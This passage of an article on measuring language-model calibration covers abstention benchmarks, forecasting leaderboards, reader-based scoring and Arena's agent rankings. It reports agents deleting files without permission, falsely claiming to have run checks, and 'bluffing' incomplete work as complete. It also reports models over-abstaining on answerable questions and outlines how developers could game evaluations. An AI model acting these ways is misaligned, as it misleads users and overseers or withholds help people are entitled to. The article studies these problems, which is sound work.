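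A single penalty also shows only whether a model's confidence is above or below one threshold. Suppose a test instead used every threshold $t$ from 0 to 1, gave $1-t$ points for a right answer and deducted $t$ points for a wrong one. If a model answered whenever its stated confidence $y$ exceeded the threshold, its average score across thresholds would be exactly half of $x-(y-x)^2$, where $x$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Using the Brier score with a point added for being right is therefore equivalent to applying every possible penalty at once, which suits a leaderboard whose users face very different stakes.

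### Benchmarks that count abstentions

Most established tests don't penalize wrong answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four of the best-known tests (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) give no credit for abstaining, while random guessing earns an average of a quarter of a point per question on MMLU.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is a benchmark that does penalise errors more than abstentions. It tests how well models recall facts from professional and academic fields without searching the web. Its main index runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. In April 2026, in a newsletter that tracks benchmark results, Doroshenko listed Claude Opus 4.7 second among 367 entries. Its score was 26.17, which means its right answers outnumbered its wrong ones by only about 26 per hundred questions.

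This index deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, so a model raises its expected score by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure. The index can discourage wild guesses, but it can't encourage hedging, because a model that is 60% sure does best to answer and gets no extra credit for adding "probably".

*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows that models with the same accuracy can make errors at very different rates. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described the subject of a question correctly 38.8% of the time, but Llama gave a wrong description 30.0% of the time and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama abstained on nearly a third of the questions and Gemma on fewer than 3%. If a correct description earned one point and a wrong one lost one point, Llama would score about 9 per hundred questions and Gemma about −20.

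Models can also abstain too much. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions in *KGHaluBench*. The paper recommends that when a model abstains, it should at least tell the user where to find the answer. *Know2Guess* (2026) measures the problem by mixing questions that a model should answer with questions it should not. Qwen3-8B abstained on all of the questions where it should have, but also on 36% of those it should have answered. Llama-3-8B abstained on only 11% of the questions where it should have. The most reliable model, Qwen3.5-9B, abstained on 92% of the questions where it should have and on 6% of those it should have answered.

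*Know2Guess* also separates refusals from admissions of ignorance. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, gave replies that looked like policy refusals 67% of the time, so a benchmark that counted those replies as admissions of ignorance would have rated it as very humble.

### Forecasting leaderboards

Forecasting leaderboards come closest to scoring stated confidence in full. Models assign probabilities to events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have memorised the outcomes. The operator scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) built one such benchmark, Prophet Arena, from real-world events.

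The larger ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets such as Polymarket and generates others from economic, financial and conflict data. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index adjusted for question difficulty, where 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the best AI systems now likely forecast about as well as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute, which runs the benchmark, last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate how they would do on today's questions. It planned a new round for the autumn.

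Only months earlier, models did clearly worse than superforecasters on the market questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported average Brier scores of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison. It also noted that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median in March, but only one did in April, after more questions had resolved.

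Such reversals are to be expected when the differences are so small. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, an earlier analysis by the institute, estimated the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of progress in AI. In a lottery, that lead would give a win rate of 50.85%, or about 6 rating points, and confirming it at two standard errors would take about 13,800 battles. Comparing the scores directly would take only about 310 questions if the difference between the two scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions.

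Some claims of parity outside the live leaderboard rest on weaker evidence. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such results, describes a test against market prices that used only 64 questions, too few to distinguish the model's accuracy from the market's. It also warns about tests on past events, where a model's web search can turn up pages written after the outcome was known.

A good Brier score doesn't always show that a model has judged its own uncertainty well. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares their scores with the score they would have got by repeating that price. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough resolved questions had done worse than the price. After allowing for the large number of comparisons, Dominus found none that had beaten it. A model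 that copied the price would have outscored most of the forecasters without making any judgement of its own.

Someone who only wants a good forecast needn't care where the probability came from. But when a user asks about the Suez Canal, no market provides a probability that the model's answer is correct, so the model has to estimate how reliable its own memory is. None of these results shows that skill at forecasting elections or share prices carries over to this task.

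### Judging an answer by what readers do with it

Chat users mostly read prose rather than the numerical probabilities that forecasting leaderboards score. An evaluator can avoid converting the prose into numbers by giving it to readers and scoring the forecasts they make after reading it.

Band and colleagues developed this idea in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024). They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated predictions about related questions. They first trained Llama 2 7B to write passages with statements of confidence, such as an estimated chance that a claim is true. They then used reinforcement learning to reward passages from which a simulated reader could give calibrated answers. The objective is strictly proper, so making the reader surer than the facts warrant can't raise the model's expected reward. In tests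 with simulated and human readers, the trained model was better calibrated than versions trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate.

The reader's decisions also show when a hedge is useful. The model in the earlier example gets 792 of 800 familiar questions right and 140 of 200 harder ones. Suppose the reader loses ten units by acting on a wrong answer and one unit by checking an answer, and that a check always reveals the truth. A sensible reader checks whenever the chance of error is above 10%.

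| How the model words its 1,000 answers | What readers do | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges on the 200 harder questions only | Act on 800, check 200 | 280 |
| Never hedges | Act on all | 680 |
| Adds "93% sure" to every answer | Act on all | 680 |
| Adds "probably" to every answer | Check all | 1,000 |

All four versions of the model have the same factual knowledge, and the calibrated "93% sure" helps readers no more than having no hedge. If each error meant a loss of 100 units instead, the total loss from unhedged answers would be far larger, while the loss from the blanket "probably" would stay the same. The ranking of the versions therefore depends on the stakes the evaluator chooses.

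To turn this into a battle, an arena could show the two models' answers to different readers, ask each reader to put a probability on the same checkable claim, and compare their Brier scores by either of the methods above. A reader who saw both answers could use one to correct the other, so each should see only one. The readers' scores would partly reflect what they already knew. Assigning readers at random and averaging over many of them would even out those differences but add to the cost. Simulated readers would be cheaper, though a developer could tune a model's answers to the simulation.

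Human readers also have biases, such as the undue trust in longer explanations that Steyvers and colleagues found. Under this scoring, a model that gained undue trust through long answers would score worse, because its readers would put too much probability on false claims. The scoring would therefore favor models that keep doubtful answers short or state the doubt where readers notice it. This is a large advantage over a preference vote, in which the same undue trust earns the model votes.

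### Arena's Alignment Index for agents

On 8 October 2026, Arena (2026) introduced the Arena Alignment Index, which measures a related kind of honesty in agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The index compares 27 models using data from 90,000 real sessions. The top scorers include Grok 4.7, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and newer generations score better than older ones. Arena reports that some agents still delete files without permission or claim to have run checks they never ran.

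The claim about checks bears only indirectly on stated confidence. An agent that writes "I tested this and it works" without having run a test gives the user a false reason for certainty. But an agent can report its checks accurately and still be badly overconfident. It could truthfully say that it hasn't tested the code, add that the code will certainly work, and be wrong half the time. Arena's announcement mentions no comparison between how sure the agents sound and how often they succeed.

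Nor do Arena's other agent rankings supply one. Arena (2026) explains that these do not rely on votes between two answers. The site assigns models to sessions at random and records what happens in each, so that differences in average results can be credited to the model. The ranking started in June 2026 with five signals:

- whether the user marked the task a success
- whether the user's comments contained more praise than complaint
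- whether the agent managed to carry out corrections
- how quickly it recovered from errors on the command line
- whether it called tools that don't exist

In late November, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranked models by task completion, praise versus complaints, steerability and command-line reliability, with alignment on a separate leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.2 led the coding ranking by 107 points.

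Arena described two relevant habits when it launched the agent ranking, but neither was one of the five signals. "Bluffing" means presenting incomplete work as complete when the agent could have disclosed the gap. "Bluster" means sounding firm towards a user and then giving way under pressure. Bluster in particular would be hard to score, because an agent that backs down may have been overconfident at first or may be too compliant afterwards.

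Agent sessions would still be a good place to score confidence, because the outcome often arrives within minutes. About 41% of the sessions in one week ran commands on a computer, and the computer reports whether each command worked. Arena's software could ask an agent for the probability that a program will pass its tests, run the tests, and add the Brier score as another signal. Random assignment would make the comparison between models fair without pairing, and the score would not depend on whether the user liked the agent's tone.

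### Vague words and questions without answers

Outside such cases, someone has to decide what probability a phrase like "probably" stands for. Small errors in that choice have little effect on the Brier score. If the true chance is 70%, reading "probably" as 60% or 80% adds 0.01 to the expected loss, while reading an answer with no hedge as 100% adds 0.09. A rough translation would therefore still distinguish a model that hedges on such questions from one that never does, but not two models that both hedge sensibly. A developer who knew the translation table could also choose words that scored well but meant something else to users.

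Asking the model for a percentage avoids the table, but the score then measures the percentage, not the prose. A developer could train the model to report 70% when an evaluator asks and to write "It opened in 1869" with no hedge when a user asks. The evaluation would need to score the ordinary answer, or at least check that its confidence matches the percentage.

Another objection is that a calibrated model can be uninformative, like the one that adds "93% sure" to everything. That is a good reason not to rank models by calibration alone, but the Brier score already accounts for how informative a model's confidence is. Of two calibrated models answering the same 1,000 questions, the one that gives 99% confidence on the familiar questions and 70% on the harder ones has a lower average loss (0.050) than the one that always gives 93% (0.063).

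The Brier score protects less well against trivial claims. If the evaluator scores every claim a model makes, the model can improve its average by adding, with 100% confidence, that Egypt is in Africa. The evaluator can prevent this by choosing the question in advance and scoring only the claim that answers it, as the test with readers does.

The main limitation of this approach is that many people ask Arena's models for advice, opinions or fiction, where the right level of confidence can't be checked against later facts. Coverage of checkable claims is also thin so far. Arena has labelled claims from about 130,000 text battles for its factuality ranking, compared with more than nine million votes in its main ranking.

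That ranking shows one way to combine the two kinds of evidence. It uses both votes and fact-checks in a single Bradley-Terry fit, with a default weight of 25% on the fact-checks. A confidence score could be added in the same way for the battles that have one, and votes would decide the rest. Arena would choose the score's weight.

If calibration counted at all toward a model's ranking, developers would have a direct reason to make their models hedge accurately on checkable questions. It is uncertain whether the models would also hedge accurately when giving medical or legal advice, where users may need it more and nobody scores it. A developer could test this by training a model on scored questions from some fields and measuring its calibration in others. Band and colleagues' model, trained on trivia, remained better calibrated than the models it was compared with on science and biomedical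 questions. This is encouraging, but those questions also had answer keys.
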